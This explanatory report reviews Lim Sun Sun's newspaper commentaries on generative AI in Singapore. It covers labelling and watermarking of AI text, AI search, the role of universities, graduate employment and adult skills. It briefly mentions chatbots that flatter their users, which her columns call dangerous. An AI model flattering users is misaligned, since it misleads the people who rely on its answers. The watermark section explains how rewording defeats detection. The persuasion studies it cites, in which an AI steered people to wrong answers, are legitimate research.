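# Lim Sun Sun on generative AI in Singapore's schools, universities and workplaces

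## Lim Sun Sun and her newspaper commentaries on technology

Lim Sun Sun is a Singaporean scholar of media and communication who studies how people live with new technology. She is a professor and a vice-president at Singapore Management University (SMU), and she writes a monthly technology column for The Straits Times, the country's largest-circulation broadsheet. Since early 2023 she has repeatedly written commentaries, or signed opinion articles, about generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, images or other content on request. In them, she argues for steps that schools, universities, employers and the government should take.

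### Research and public roles

Much of Lim's research concerns technology domestication, the study of how households and workplaces take up a technology and "tame" it to fit daily life. A family that buys a tablet, for example, has to decide where to keep it, who may use it and for how long, and the family's routines change in the process. *Curriculum Vitae* (Lim, 2022) lists a comparison of middle-class families in China and South Korea, a study of Vietnamese pre-schoolers' use of tablets, and a 2003 article on older Singaporeans and new media. Her other fields are AI ethics and the future of work, where she co-wrote a 2021 review of what prepares workplaces for digital change.

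She dated that CV 29 December 2022, four weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The research behind her first columns on generative AI therefore dealt with mobile phones, social media, tablets and contact-tracing during the pandemic. In 2023 she applied what she knew of these earlier technologies to chatbots, which was a sensible way to start but left open whether chatbots behave the same way.

From 2017 to 2022, Lim headed humanities, arts and social sciences at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, a post equivalent to dean. She replaced a traditional liberal-arts curriculum with one on how those subjects intersect with engineering, and added two minors, including one in design, technology and society, so that future engineers and architects would study questions such as AI ethics in some depth.

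For part of that time, from 2018 to 2020, she was also a Nominated Member of Parliament. Singapore's President appoints up to nine of these unelected members, on the advice of a parliamentary select committee, to bring independent voices into Parliament. They can speak on any matter and vote on ordinary bills, but not on constitutional amendments, budget bills or motions of no confidence. In Parliament and on various committees, Lim took up the governance of big data, children's digital rights, the shortage of women in the technology sector, and the teaching of digital literacy, meaning the ability to find, judge and use digital information and tools. Her CV also lists "regulatory overreach in eradicating online falsehoods". Parliament passed a law against online falsehoods in 2019, during her term.

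Singapore Management University (2022) announced Lim's appointment as Vice President, Partnerships and Engagement, from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release. The job covers industry partnerships, innovation and entrepreneurship, and the university's international work.

### Why she writes for newspapers

By the end of 2022 Lim had published 69 op-eds, on top of more than 90 academic publications. In *Sun Sun Lim, VP (Partnerships and Engagement)*, a 2025 interview for the public-sector news site GovInsider, she told Roy Choudhury that she writes op-eds because she has been averse to leaving her findings only in journal articles and academic books. She wants people to understand why designers build a product's interface as they do, how the company behind it makes money, and how its algorithms choose what each person sees. She believes this understanding will lead people to use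 technology more critically.

Much of her work relies on her belief that knowledge changes behaviour. If it does, education is the natural remedy for most of her worries about AI, and it is what she usually recommends. In the interview she states the belief without defending it.

Her account of her own impact is similarly hard to test. She says success "isn't just about citations, institutional buy-in or media coverage", and looks for what she calls qualitative shifts, such as parents, teachers and policymakers starting to think about fairness and social consequences, or renewed trust in institutions that use technology. These are reasonable aims for a newspaper column, but opinion changes for many reasons, and nobody could tell from such shifts which ones Lim had contributed to.

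Lim draws her views from her work as an ethnographer, a researcher who observes people in their own surroundings. She has spent time in homes across Asia and in workplaces. She recalled a mother in Ho Chi Minh City who spoke no English and marvelled at her toddler reciting the alphabet, and an elderly worker in Singapore who praised a cleaning robot for lightening his load. She has also watched organisations gain efficiency from a technology while it divided their teams. She concludes that an innovation has to be "well-grounded in everyday social realities" to do the most good. Such fieldwork is good for learning what a tool means to the person using it, but it provides little evidence of how common an experience is or how large an effect is.

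### The SimplyGo dispute

Lim's treatment of a dispute over how commuters pay bus and train fares shows how she moves from a user's experience to policy. For years Singapore's commuters had paid with EZ-Link cards, and the gate showed them the fare and remaining balance as they tapped out. The Land Transport Authority planned to move everyone by 1 June 2024 to SimplyGo, which keeps the balance in an online account and could not show fares and balances at gates or on bus card readers. The authority dropped the deadline after a public outcry, as The Straits Times' *The great communication catch-up* (2024) recounted, and announced on 22 January 2024 that the old system would stay. In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions*, the minister then answered members who asked why keeping it needed another S$40 million.

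Lim (2024) begins *Trust*, a column published two days after the announcement, with the passenger's experience at the gate. She uses the design theorist Donald Norman's idea that people respond to an object on three levels: by instinct, through using it, and on later reflection. People also have a mental model of how a transaction should proceed and end. A drinks machine fits that model. It lights up only the drinks the buyer's money will cover, the can lands with a thud, and the change jangles. Many cash machines return the card before the money so that customers do not leave the card behind. SimplyGo does not fit the model, because the passenger taps out without learning the price and has to open an app to find it, at a time when scams and living costs have made people watchful about small sums.

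Lim makes the passengers' case but does not ask for the fare to be shown at the gate, as they wanted. The authority had explained that this would delay each commuter by a few seconds, and she accepts that, if so, "the collective good should prevail". She calls on the authority to earn trust in some other way before it retires the old cards, by offering strong incentives to use the app, prompt notice of each fare, tips for saving money and a better route planner.

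The diagnosis is persuasive, since people were complaining about fares and balances. The remedy is weaker because it relies on using the app, a step that Lim says commuters found cumbersome, and it offers nothing to a passenger without a smartphone. She cites no survey of commuters and argues from design theory and from machines that her readers know. In the GovInsider interview she described the importance of trust as an unexpected lesson, although she had co-written an article in 2022 on public confidence in Singapore's contact-tracing schemes.

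She had already applied the same reasoning to AI once, and would soon have reason to do so again. In 2023 she proposed that readers be told when a machine wrote a text. There too, she started with a person who lacks information and asked the institution that holds it to disclose it.

### *Humanising Technology*

The SimplyGo column is the first essay in *Humanising Technology* (Lim, 2025), a collection of 50 of her commentaries that World Scientific published in 2025 with a 2026 imprint. The book's five themes are design and big data, digital parenting and young people, AI ethics, education and upskilling, and social inclusion. Each theme gets between 42 and 45 pages, so AI is one concern among several, and generative AI is only part of the discussion of AI.

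Each theme has an introduction. In the one on AI ethics, *Ethical AI*, Lim (2025) writes that she keeps returning to the subject "not because it is fashionable, but because it is urgent". She complains that companies and governments promise AI will serve humanity while chatbots repeat old prejudices, algorithms deepen inequality, and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) make it harder to know what is true. These problems have different causes, so a rule that addresses one may do nothing about another. A chatbot can pick up prejudice from its training data without anyone intending it, whereas a deepfake often requires someone who means to deceive.

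In *Learn, Unlearn, Relearn*, Lim (2025) opens her introduction to the skills section by observing that the half-life of knowledge has rarely felt so short. She writes that learning now lasts a lifetime and no longer runs in a straight line, because people must also discard what they learned and start again as technologies change. This passage is about knowledge becoming obsolete, but in her columns on adult skills she also argues that people lose skills they don't use. The distinction matters to course designers because workers with obsolete knowledge need new material, while those with rusty skills need to practise something they once did well.

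In *Making Technology Work for Everyone*, the introduction to the last section, Lim (2025) discusses who benefits from technology. She argues that technologies tend to reproduce the class, age, gender and ethnic norms of the societies that build them, so people who are already vulnerable may be more exposed to harm. Researchers use the term "digital divide" for unequal access to digital technology or unequal ability to benefit from it.

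### Her place in the system she writes about

Singapore's Ministry of Education runs most of the country's schools and sets the national curriculum. The publicly funded universities, including SMU, have their own governing boards and make their own decisions about teaching, but they work within the ministry's policies and get much of their money from it. SkillsFuture is the national programme of subsidised training for adults. It also gives citizens aged 25 and over credit to spend on approved courses, including some run by universities.

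Lim has a stake in several of the subjects she writes about. She helps to run SMU, and in 2023 she and its president, Lily Kong, wrote a column called *With generative AI, do we still need unis?* (Kong and Lim, 2023). It concluded in favour of universities, as one would expect given their jobs. SMU also sells training in AI. In The Straits Times' *How not to use AI is a skill Singapore must master* (2025), Lim described a course called ChatGPT for Educators as "particularly well received"; the provider is SMU Academy, the university's arm for adult learners. A few months later, in The Business Times' *When AI stands for augmented intelligence* (2025), she drew lessons from AI judges at a start-up competition that SMU had hosted, in a field she oversees as a vice-president.

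She also sits on the SkillsFuture Research Advisory Panel, which Singapore Management University (2024) mentioned in its summary of her column calling for more support for adult skills. The Straits Times, which carries most of her columns, also has ties to her employer, SMU. It held its 2026 education forum, on AI in universities, in partnership with SMU on the university's campus, according to Singapore Management University's *AI in higher education* (2026).

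Readers can easily discover most of this because Lim's bylines give her SMU posts. A less visible interest appears in her 2022 CV, where she wrote that she advises leading technology companies on product innovation, trust and safety policies, and public education. She did not name the companies, and the bylines of her 2025 columns do not mention such work. She still explicitly attacks the industry's habit of putting engagement before safety.

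Lim's university and SkillsFuture roles give her first-hand knowledge of what teachers and adult learners struggle with. They also give her a stake in the conclusion she most often reaches, that people need more education and training, so that conclusion needs support from evidence gathered by people with less at stake.

### The commentaries on generative AI

The table below lists thirteen commentaries, published between 2023 and April 2026, that deal wholly or partly with generative AI or the skills it affects. Singapore Management University (SMU) posts short summaries of its professors' press articles, and most entries are based on these summaries. SMU's *Inside the Mind of Sun Sun Lim* features the piece on labelling.

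Lim has also written about one-sided relationships between people and chatbots, a subject outside schools and offices. Singapore Management University (2023) summarised a column on it from March of that year, and Lim returned to it in Lim (2025), *Some chatbots tell you what you want to hear. This is dangerous*, in a piece on teenagers later the same month, and in her 2026 column on online safety. Of her commentaries, these are the closest to her research on families. In a public lecture on growing up with AI, organised by Singapore Management University, she advised parents to use the same apps as their children, much as an ethnographer would.

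| Date | Outlet | Co-author | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | City Perspectives (SMU) | None | Labelling AI-written text | Singapore Management University |
| 21 March 2023 | The Straits Times | None | One-sided relationships with chatbots | Singapore Management University |
| 11 April 2023 | The Straits Times | None | Deepfakes and how to check images | Singapore Management University |
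| 5 June 2023 | The Straits Times | None | AI search and digital literacy | Singapore Management University |
| 2023 | The Straits Times | Lily Kong, SMU | The purpose of universities | Kong and Lim |
| 1 December 2023 | The Straits Times | None | Staff training, a year after ChatGPT | Singapore Management University |
| 3 December 2024 | The Straits Times | Andrew Yee, Nanyang Technological University | Social media bans and AI ethics for teenagers | Singapore Management University |
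| 14 December 2024 | The Straits Times | None | Adult skills that decline early | Singapore Management University |
| 2 July 2025 | The Straits Times | None | Chatbots that flatter their users | Lim |
| 28 July 2025 | The Straits Times | None | Chatbots as confidants for teenagers | Singapore Management University |
| 21 August 2025 | The Straits Times | None | Learning when not to use AI | The Straits Times |
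| 17 December 2025 | The Business Times | None | AI as a judge of start-ups | The Business Times |
| 8 April 2026 | The Straits Times | None | Online safety for minors, including flattering chatbots | Singapore Management University |

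## 2023: labelling AI-written text and preparing readers for AI search

Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, The Straits Times published Lim's proposal that AI should have to identify itself. *Human or bot?* (Lim, 2023) starts with Captcha, the test that asks website visitors to decipher squiggly letters or pick out the traffic lights in a grid of pictures. Websites use it to keep out bots, automated programs that copy data, fill in forms or click on advertisements to generate revenue. Lim observes that people have to prove to machines that they are human, while a machine that writes for people does not have to identify itself.

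Lim argues that readers cannot make up for this by being careful. ChatGPT learned from human writing and imitates it with few telltale signs, so urging consumers to sharpen their digital literacy "rings hollow". She says developers and regulators should instead advance the labelling and watermarking of AI output. She does not distinguish between the two. Every reader can see a label, but a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that reveals where the content came from only to people who have a detector and think to use it.

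The column closes with the science-fiction fear that humans will one day kowtow to robots, and Lim jokes that the day has already come. Her actual concern is deception. In her column on one-sided relationships the following month, she asked for strict transparency standards for companies and public figures who use bots to talk to their audiences, according to Singapore Management University.

The comparison with Captcha is limited because a website can turn away a visitor who fails the test, but a reader has no such power over a text. Readers rely on whoever makes or publishes the text to disclose that AI wrote it, and those people need a reason to do so.

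### CNET and the medical abstracts

Lim's first example was CNET, a technology news site that had been publishing AI-drafted explainers on personal finance since November 2022 under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Fortune (2023) reported that readers could learn about the AI only by clicking on that byline. Lim describes the articles as authored by an AI bot, but according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that editors had written the outlines and then expanded and edited the drafts. She also said that the site had used its own AI tool, not ChatGPT, on 77 stories.

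According to CNET's AI-written explainer on compound interest, $10,000 saved at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, but the right figure is $300. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* lists four more errors in the same piece, including a wrong figure for the cost of a car loan. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 of the 77 articles carried corrections after an internal audit.

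CNET hid from its readers that a machine had drafted the text, when it could easily have told them in a plain byline. But a label would not have corrected the arithmetic mistake. The editors knew about the machine and still let the mistake through, though a reader with a calculator could have caught it. The case gives good reason for disclosure but does little to show that careful reading is useless.

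Her other example was an experiment led from Northwestern University, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write 50 more from the same titles. Four reviewers each read 25 abstracts and judged whether each one was real or generated. They mistook 16 of the 50 generated abstracts for real ones, the 32% that Lim cites. They also mistook seven of the 50 real abstracts (14%) for generated ones, which she does not mention.

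The four reviewers belonged to the study team and knew that some of the abstracts were fake. Gao and colleagues suspected that readers who did not know this might do worse. With only 50 fakes in the test, the true miss rate for reviewers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. The four judged 77 of the 100 abstracts correctly, compared with the 50 expected from guessing, so they had some ability to tell real from fake, though it was weak. False alarms matter in a school or university because each one puts an honest writer under suspicion. The experiment used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, so its figures do not measure how well people can spot the output of current models.

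### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, a model could just as easily choose "overcast" or "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses this example to explain that a watermark hides its pattern in such low-stakes choices.

Suppose, in a simplified scheme that is not the one OpenAI or Anthropic uses, that a secret rule marks half of all words as "favoured", and the model picks favoured words more often when several words would fit. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about 100 favoured words in a text of 200. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much that count varies, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or about 7.1. If a detector that uses the rule counts 130 favoured words, that is 30 more than expected, or 4.2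 standard deviations. Fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of that length would score so high by chance.

The method fails on short texts because the share of favoured words varies more by chance. If that share is again 65% in a 40-word text, the detector finds 26 favoured words, compared with the 20 expected by chance. That is only 1.9 standard deviations above the expected number, and about one in 25 human-written texts of that length would score at least as high.

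Rewording quickly defeats the test because in many real schemes the secret rule also depends on the preceding words, so changing one word spoils the test for several after it. Suppose the rule looks back three words and an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word still carries the signal only if it and the three before it all survive, which has a probability of 0.75 to the fourth power, or 32%. The expected count in the 200-word text falls from 130 to about 109. A detector set to flag no more than 1% of human writers would need a count of at least 117, so it would catch only about one in six of the reworded texts.

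OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, gave results similar to the numbers above, though this is partly luck because those numbers are invented. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, textGrain's detector caught about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (word fragments, so roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens. After a quarter of the words were changed, it caught 17%. Detection was also substantially worse for mathematical text, because it leaves less freedom in the choice of words.

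No improvement in the detector can make it catch text from other developers' models. Anthropic's key can show only that Claude, its own model, was likely involved. Text from another company's model would carry a different watermark or none, and anyone who runs a freely downloadable model can leave the watermark out. A negative result is therefore no evidence that a human wrote the text.

A positive result is hard to interpret too. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A Singaporean student who wrote an essay in Mandarin and had Claude translate it would hand in fully watermarked work, although the ideas were the student's own. If a university checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly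 flag about 100 of them.

### What happened to the proposal

In February 2023 Lim wrote that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was reportedly not yet using it. She thought such efforts boded well for industry self-regulation, provided that companies tested them rigorously and used them at scale. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it was still considering the watermark. It was holding back because anyone could remove the mark by running the text through a translator or another model, and because watermarking might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It put images and audio first because it considered them riskier.

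The companies acted because of the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Later that month, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks and let developers anywhere turn on watermarking.

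Lim's readers in Singapore gain less from this than she had hoped. OpenAI is not watermarking ChatGPT text outside the EU by default, and Rijo reported that it restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide, but only because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. According to the United Nations University, the code of practice that accompanies the EU rules also leaves out texts of under 200 tokens, which include most social media posts and many chatbot replies.

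Other parts of the Act come closer to the visible disclosure that Lim wanted. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The second duty has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. If CNET published its explainers in Europe today, they might well qualify for this exception and could perhaps keep the same byline, since staff edited them and each carried an editor's name.

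Lim also pointed to China, whose rules on AI-generated content had taken effect on 10 January 2023. They required providers to audit such content and forbade anyone to delete or conceal its watermarks. She conceded that critics might call this heavy-handed and possible only because Chinese users must register under their real names, but thought the methods might "prove instructive". China has since gone further, with rules in force since September 2025 that require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find or suspect AI content. This addresses a weakness in the European approach, where readers may never be told about a machine-readable mark.

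However, the Chinese rules do more than inform readers. The methods Lim recommends studying include a database for identifying "illegal and fallacious information", and the 2023 rules ban uses of AI that undermine the public interest. A government can use such powers to suppress accurate criticism as well as fakes, a risk Lim does not discuss. A country can require labels without adopting such powers.

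Unlike China, Singapore has no general requirement to label AI-generated content. Its voluntary 2024 framework for generative AI encourages developers to adopt watermarks and other records of origin. A law passed the same year bans realistic fabricated footage of candidates during elections, but it does not cover undisclosed AI authorship in general, which was Lim's complaint.

Labels can end the deception that troubled Lim by telling people who wrote a text, but they may not limit the spread of falsehoods, which would require people to read the text more sceptically. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Most participants believed the label they saw,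 but it made no significant difference to how far the argument changed their views or how accurate they thought it was.

### The June column on AI search

Four months later, Lim wrote about readers who already know they are dealing with a machine. A search engine returns links for the user to open and compare, whereas a chatbot that searches the web returns a finished answer. In "Online search is changing. So must our digital skills", published in The Straits Times on 5 June 2023, she warned that these "prefab answers" could let critical thinking atrophy. She later extended this worry to adults' skills at work. According to SMU's summary, the article also discussed how adverts affect AI searches, urged users to check answers against other sources, and called for a systematic effort to raise digital literacy.

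In February, Lim had said that appeals to digital literacy ring hollow, but the two columns are mostly compatible because they concern different tasks. Readers cannot reliably tell whether a machine wrote a well-written paragraph, so they need a label. A label does not show whether the paragraph's factual claims are true, but readers can check those with time and another source. Lim had not given up on education before June. About two years into the pandemic, she had already argued in *Deepening Digital Literacy through Algorithmic Explainers* for adding an awareness of algorithms to the list of necessary digital skills.

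Some tension remains because, in the February column, Lim presents inaccurate text as a reason for labels and dismisses discernment in general, not only the ability to discern authorship. If she had limited the point to authorship, she would have had to concede that a careful reader can catch errors like CNET's.

Her advice to consult other sources is also sounder than one alternative. An article from ASCD, an American association for educators, suggests that pupils must now learn to assess the plausibility, bias and limitations of a generated explanation, instead of judging credibility across several texts. Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's text is true. Gao and colleagues found that the invented numbers of patients in the Northwestern study's fake abstracts were similar to those in the real studies, so a reader who checked only whether the figures looked reasonable would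 have accepted them.

### Accuracy and advertising

AI search has become accurate enough that checking its answers feels like a waste of time. Verdict, a business and technology news site, cites a study by the AI platform Oumi of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. With Google's Gemini 3 model, 91% of the summaries contained the correct answer. Someone who checks every answer will usually find nothing wrong, and may reasonably stop checking. But at that rate, a person who asks ten unrelated questions has about a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

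Results for news are worse. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an assessment in which journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing faults in 31%. These figures are compatible with Oumi's, since an answer can be correct and still cite the wrong source. The sourcing faults are the more awkward finding for Lim's advice, because the links in an answer are the easiest place to start verifying it. Verifying everything is too much to ask of someone who turned to a chatbot to save time, but users need to look for a source of their own at least where a mistake would have serious consequences.

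Advertising in chatbots was still mostly a future possibility when Lim raised it in 2023. Google has since put adverts in AI Overviews, and in February 2026 OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT with American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answers and promises that they do not influence what ChatGPT writes.

Here the approach in the June column has to be combined with the February column's remedy, disclosure. A user who compares several sources may find that a recommended product is poor, but not that its maker paid for the recommendation, unless someone discloses it. OpenAI's labels disclose this for the adverts themselves. Users cannot check the company's promise about the answers, because that would take an auditor with access to its systems.

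## 2023 to 2024: universities, jobs and adult skills

In May 2023, Lim turned to what students should learn now that AI can do much of the work of studying. She and SMU's president, Lily Kong, argued in The Straits Times that school-leavers still need university. Over the next 19 months, Lim extended the argument to people already in work, first urging companies to train their staff and then calling for more support for adults whose skills decline.

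### The case for universities

Kong and Lim concede that students have reason to worry. IBM's chief executive had projected that AI would affect at least 7,800 of the company's jobs within five years, and the World Economic Forum expected jobs to disappear faster than new ones appeared. But the Forum also listed the fastest-growing jobs, including sustainability specialists, business intelligence analysts and digital transformation specialists. Kong and Lim say these jobs all involve gathering and combining large amounts of information, which generative AI does well, and require an understanding of people, which they think AI lacks.

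Their example is the digital transformation specialist, who helps an organisation adopt new technology. She may know the latest automation tools, but she still has to go to the factory floor to find out why the cleaning robots are idle, and then persuade people to change their habits. A chatbot could suggest many plausible reasons, but somebody has to find out which one is true, and the workers may never have written it down.

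Kong and Lim argue that universities teach this kind of insight. In seminars, students have to respond to one another instead of listening to a lecture. In projects outside class, they might tackle plastic packaging and learn to pitch sustainability differently to a big company and a small food-stall owner. Internships, overseas placements and start-ups give them experience of the working world. Kong and Lim say students cannot outsource their learning to a bot in such settings.

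This is the weakest step in the argument. Even if jobs need human insight, people need not learn it at a university. A technician who has worked for three years in the factory with the idle robots may understand the problem better than a new graduate does. Internships and start-ups also happen largely outside the classroom, so the university's main contribution is to arrange them. To show that it adds more, Kong and Lim, who run a university, would have to compare graduates with similar people who spent the same years working. They offer no such comparison. The claim about seminars is also too strong, since a student can have a chatbot prepare remarks in advance, though it won't help much with an unexpected question.

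### Whether people still persuade better than AI

Kong and Lim say that ChatGPT may write a brilliant essay on business opportunities in Jakarta but cannot win over a business partner across a meal of mee soto, an Indonesian noodle soup. The example combines two advantages that people might have over AI: they might argue better, or the other party might trust them more because they shared a meal.

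Experiments published since then give little support to the first. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and measured how far each participant's opinion moved. In some debates the opponent, human or machine, received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. Without them, the researchers found no reliable difference between GPT-4 and the human debaters.

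The human debaters had little reason to try hard. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by paying people to persuade, in an experiment with about 1,200 participants. Participants took a quiz while a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried by text chat to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. They followed Claude's suggestion about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. Knowing that the persuader is a machine may not protect people much, because in the Stanford experiment on labels, arguments marked as AI-written changed readers' views about as much as the others did.

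Both models are now well out of date, so the human advantage in written argument that Kong and Lim assumed has probably gone. Neither experiment measured the trust involved in the second advantage, because both used brief typed exchanges between strangers who had no further dealings. A prospective partner in Jakarta wants to know whether the visitor will keep a promise and answer the phone when a shipment is late. A visitor who flies in for lunch has spent time on the relationship and has a reputation to lose. If building this kind of trust remains a human strength, students gain more from long placements, in which colleagues come to rely on them, than from practising their pitches.

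### Training staff, and the 2024 forum

Lim's next commentary on work appeared on 1 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. According to SMU, she reviewed how far generative AI had advanced and urged companies to train their staff in its possibilities and pitfalls. Companies are well placed to do this because they know which tasks and data are sensitive. But they also have a reason not to, because an employee who has learned to use AI well can take that skill to a competitor. This risk is the usual argument for subsidising training with public money. Training by employers also doesn't reach people without an employer.

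On 8 March 2024, Lim moderated a panel on AI and work at The Straits Times Education Forum, which drew nearly 330 people to SMU, according to SMU's *Coming face to face with the AI revolution* (2024). The Straits Times' *Focus on benefits of AI at workplace, not job displacement* (2024) reports the panellists' views. Ben King, who heads Google in Singapore, said AI would not necessarily replace people "because we're not competing". Jerrold Soh, a law academic at SMU, was confident that AI was creating jobs and thought some human input would always be necessary. Tan Kok Yam, chief executive of SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency behind the national training programme, expected most work to change but said elderly care was hard to automate. Lim's only recorded contribution was to ask which skills were still worth pursuing.

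Soh's point about human input is probably right, but it doesn't settle how many humans employers will need, or whether they will want beginners.

### Graduate hiring since the forum

Singapore's six publicly funded universities survey their graduates about six months after final examinations. *More Support for Graduates in Seeking Employment as Employment Outcomes Dip* (2026), a joint press release posted by the Singapore University of Social Sciences, covers 14,397 graduates of 2025. Of those who were working or looking for work, 88.9% had secured employment, down from 91.2% a year earlier. This includes people who had accepted an offer but not started, or who were setting up a business. The share already working fell more, from 87.1% to 83.4%, according to CNA's *Fewer fresh graduates found work within 6 months in 2025* (2026). The share in full-time jobs fell the most, from 79.4% to 74.4%,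 as Ang (2026) reported in The Straits Times. The median monthly salary for full-time permanent jobs stayed at S$4,500.

The previous year's graduates mostly just took longer to find work. Their employment rate at six months was two percentage points below that of the 2023 graduates, but by 12 months 95% of each group had wage records, according to SUSS. A wage record shows that a graduate has a job, but not whether the job is full-time or uses their degree.

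The labour market weakened in 2026. The Star's *More retrenchments in Singapore in Q1 2026 as job vacancies drop* (2026) reported the most retrenchments, or layoffs, since the third quarter of 2023. CNA's *Singapore retrenchments climb in Q1* (2026) reported that the retrenchment rate rose more sharply among degree holders, which the Ministry of Manpower attributed to restructuring in professional and knowledge-intensive sectors. By October, fresh graduates were taking longer to find jobs and retrenched workers were finding it harder to return to work. CNA's *Fresh grads taking longer to secure jobs* (2026) lists the under-30s and the tertiary-educated among the groups of retrenched workers with the steepest decline in re-employment.

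None of this shows how much of the damage AI caused. Graduate employment has been falling since 2022, too early for generative AI to have started the decline, and the universities blame economic uncertainty, geopolitics and the end of a post-pandemic hiring boom. Ang's report lists information and digital technologies among the course groups with higher full-time employment rates, though one might expect computing graduates to have suffered most if AI were the main cause. At the National University of Singapore, full-time employment among data science and analytics graduates fell from 80% to 75%, according to Young's *AI reshaping and creating Singapore jobs* (2026). That is about the same as the fall for graduates as a whole. There were also still 32,800 entry-level vacancies for professionals, managers, executives and technicians in March 2026, according to CNA's *Thousands of entry-level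 PMET jobs are available* (2026).

Singapore has more at stake than countries with less office work. In a commentary that SMU summarised, its dean of economics, Li Jia, wrote that a large share of the country's jobs consist of cognitive tasks in finance, professional services, public administration, logistics coordination and software, where generative AI is most capable. Li expects AI to have little effect on heavy manual work for now and to make the most skilled workers' judgment more valuable. Exposure to AI in this sense measures what AI could do, and employers may use AI to cut staff or to get more from the staff they have.

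The evidence that AI is changing beginners' work is more direct. Koh (2026) writes in *Fixing the ‘bottom rung’* that companies used to hire junior software developers to write routine code, but now expect them to check AI-generated drafts for security, logic and fit with the business. Young found that employers were favouring candidates who could use AI in real business settings, and that lack of experience was holding fresh graduates back. Kong and Lim predicted in 2023 that graduates would supervise AI, and in software that has come true. They did not foresee that this would make it harder to learn to spot bad code, a skill people gained partly by writing a lot of routine code themselves.

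This gives universities a better argument than the one in the column. If employers no longer pay beginners to learn on simple tasks, somebody else has to provide the practice. Tham (2026) reported in *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* that Singapore's President, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, called in October 2026 for a shift in tertiary education towards work-study programmes, attachments and internships. Kong and Lim recommended similar learning. But the President also wanted governments to give companies incentives to hire new graduates, and a university cannot make up for employers that won't hire them. The government has taken a step in that direction. Since October 2025, its own funded traineeship schemes have given graduates with no work experience placements in companies and public agencies.

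### The adult skills column and the PIAAC results

Lim (2024), in *As technology evolves, so must support for adult skills*, begins with the pandemic, when Singaporeans suddenly had to bank, shop, study and prove their identity online. She and fellow researchers interviewed less privileged households and saw how one disadvantage led to another. Wealthier families already had up-to-date devices, and many got training and technical help at work. People in digitally excluded households had few or old devices, patchy internet access and jobs that involved little technology. They also knew fewer people who could help.

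The column responds to a survey published four days earlier, the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and PIAAC tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. About 5,000 citizens and permanent residents took part in Singapore in 2022 and 2023. SkillsFuture Singapore's *Singapore’s Adults Register improved rankings in OECD Study on information processing skills* (2024) gives the average scores by age:

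| Skill | Aged 16–24 | Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | Aged 45–54 | Aged 55–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 285 | 280 | 261 | 242 | 219 |
| Numeracy | 298 | 296 | 282 | 265 | 241 |
| Problem-solving | 276 | 272 | 259 | 241 | 223 |

In numeracy, Singapore rose from 25th of 39 countries in the first survey, in 2014 and 2015, to 10th of 31, and its average score rose from 257 to 274. Its improvement in literacy, from 28th to 18th, is less impressive because its score went from 258 to 255, a change too small to count as a decline, while the OECD average fell from 268 to 260 and fewer countries took part. In problem-solving, which was new, Singapore came 14th with an average score.

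### When the decline begins

Lim says literacy starts to decline as early as ages 27 to 34, whereas official statements generally put the start at age 35. The Institute for Adult Learning (IAL) ran the survey in Singapore. Its report, *Skills Proficiency In Singapore* (2025), describes a steep decline from 35 onwards and also mentions losses among people aged 27 to 34.

Both figures are defensible because they measure different things. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* (2024) compares people born in the same years across the two surveys. In Singapore, those aged 27 to 34 in the second survey did worse in literacy than their birth cohort had done about eight years before. Only five other countries, including South Korea and Poland, showed a loss at that age. This was the youngest group the OECD compared in this way, so the decline may start even earlier. Scores drop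 sharply at 35, as the table shows. Singaporeans up to 34 still score above the OECD average, so some loss of literacy in a younger group may not show in the averages.

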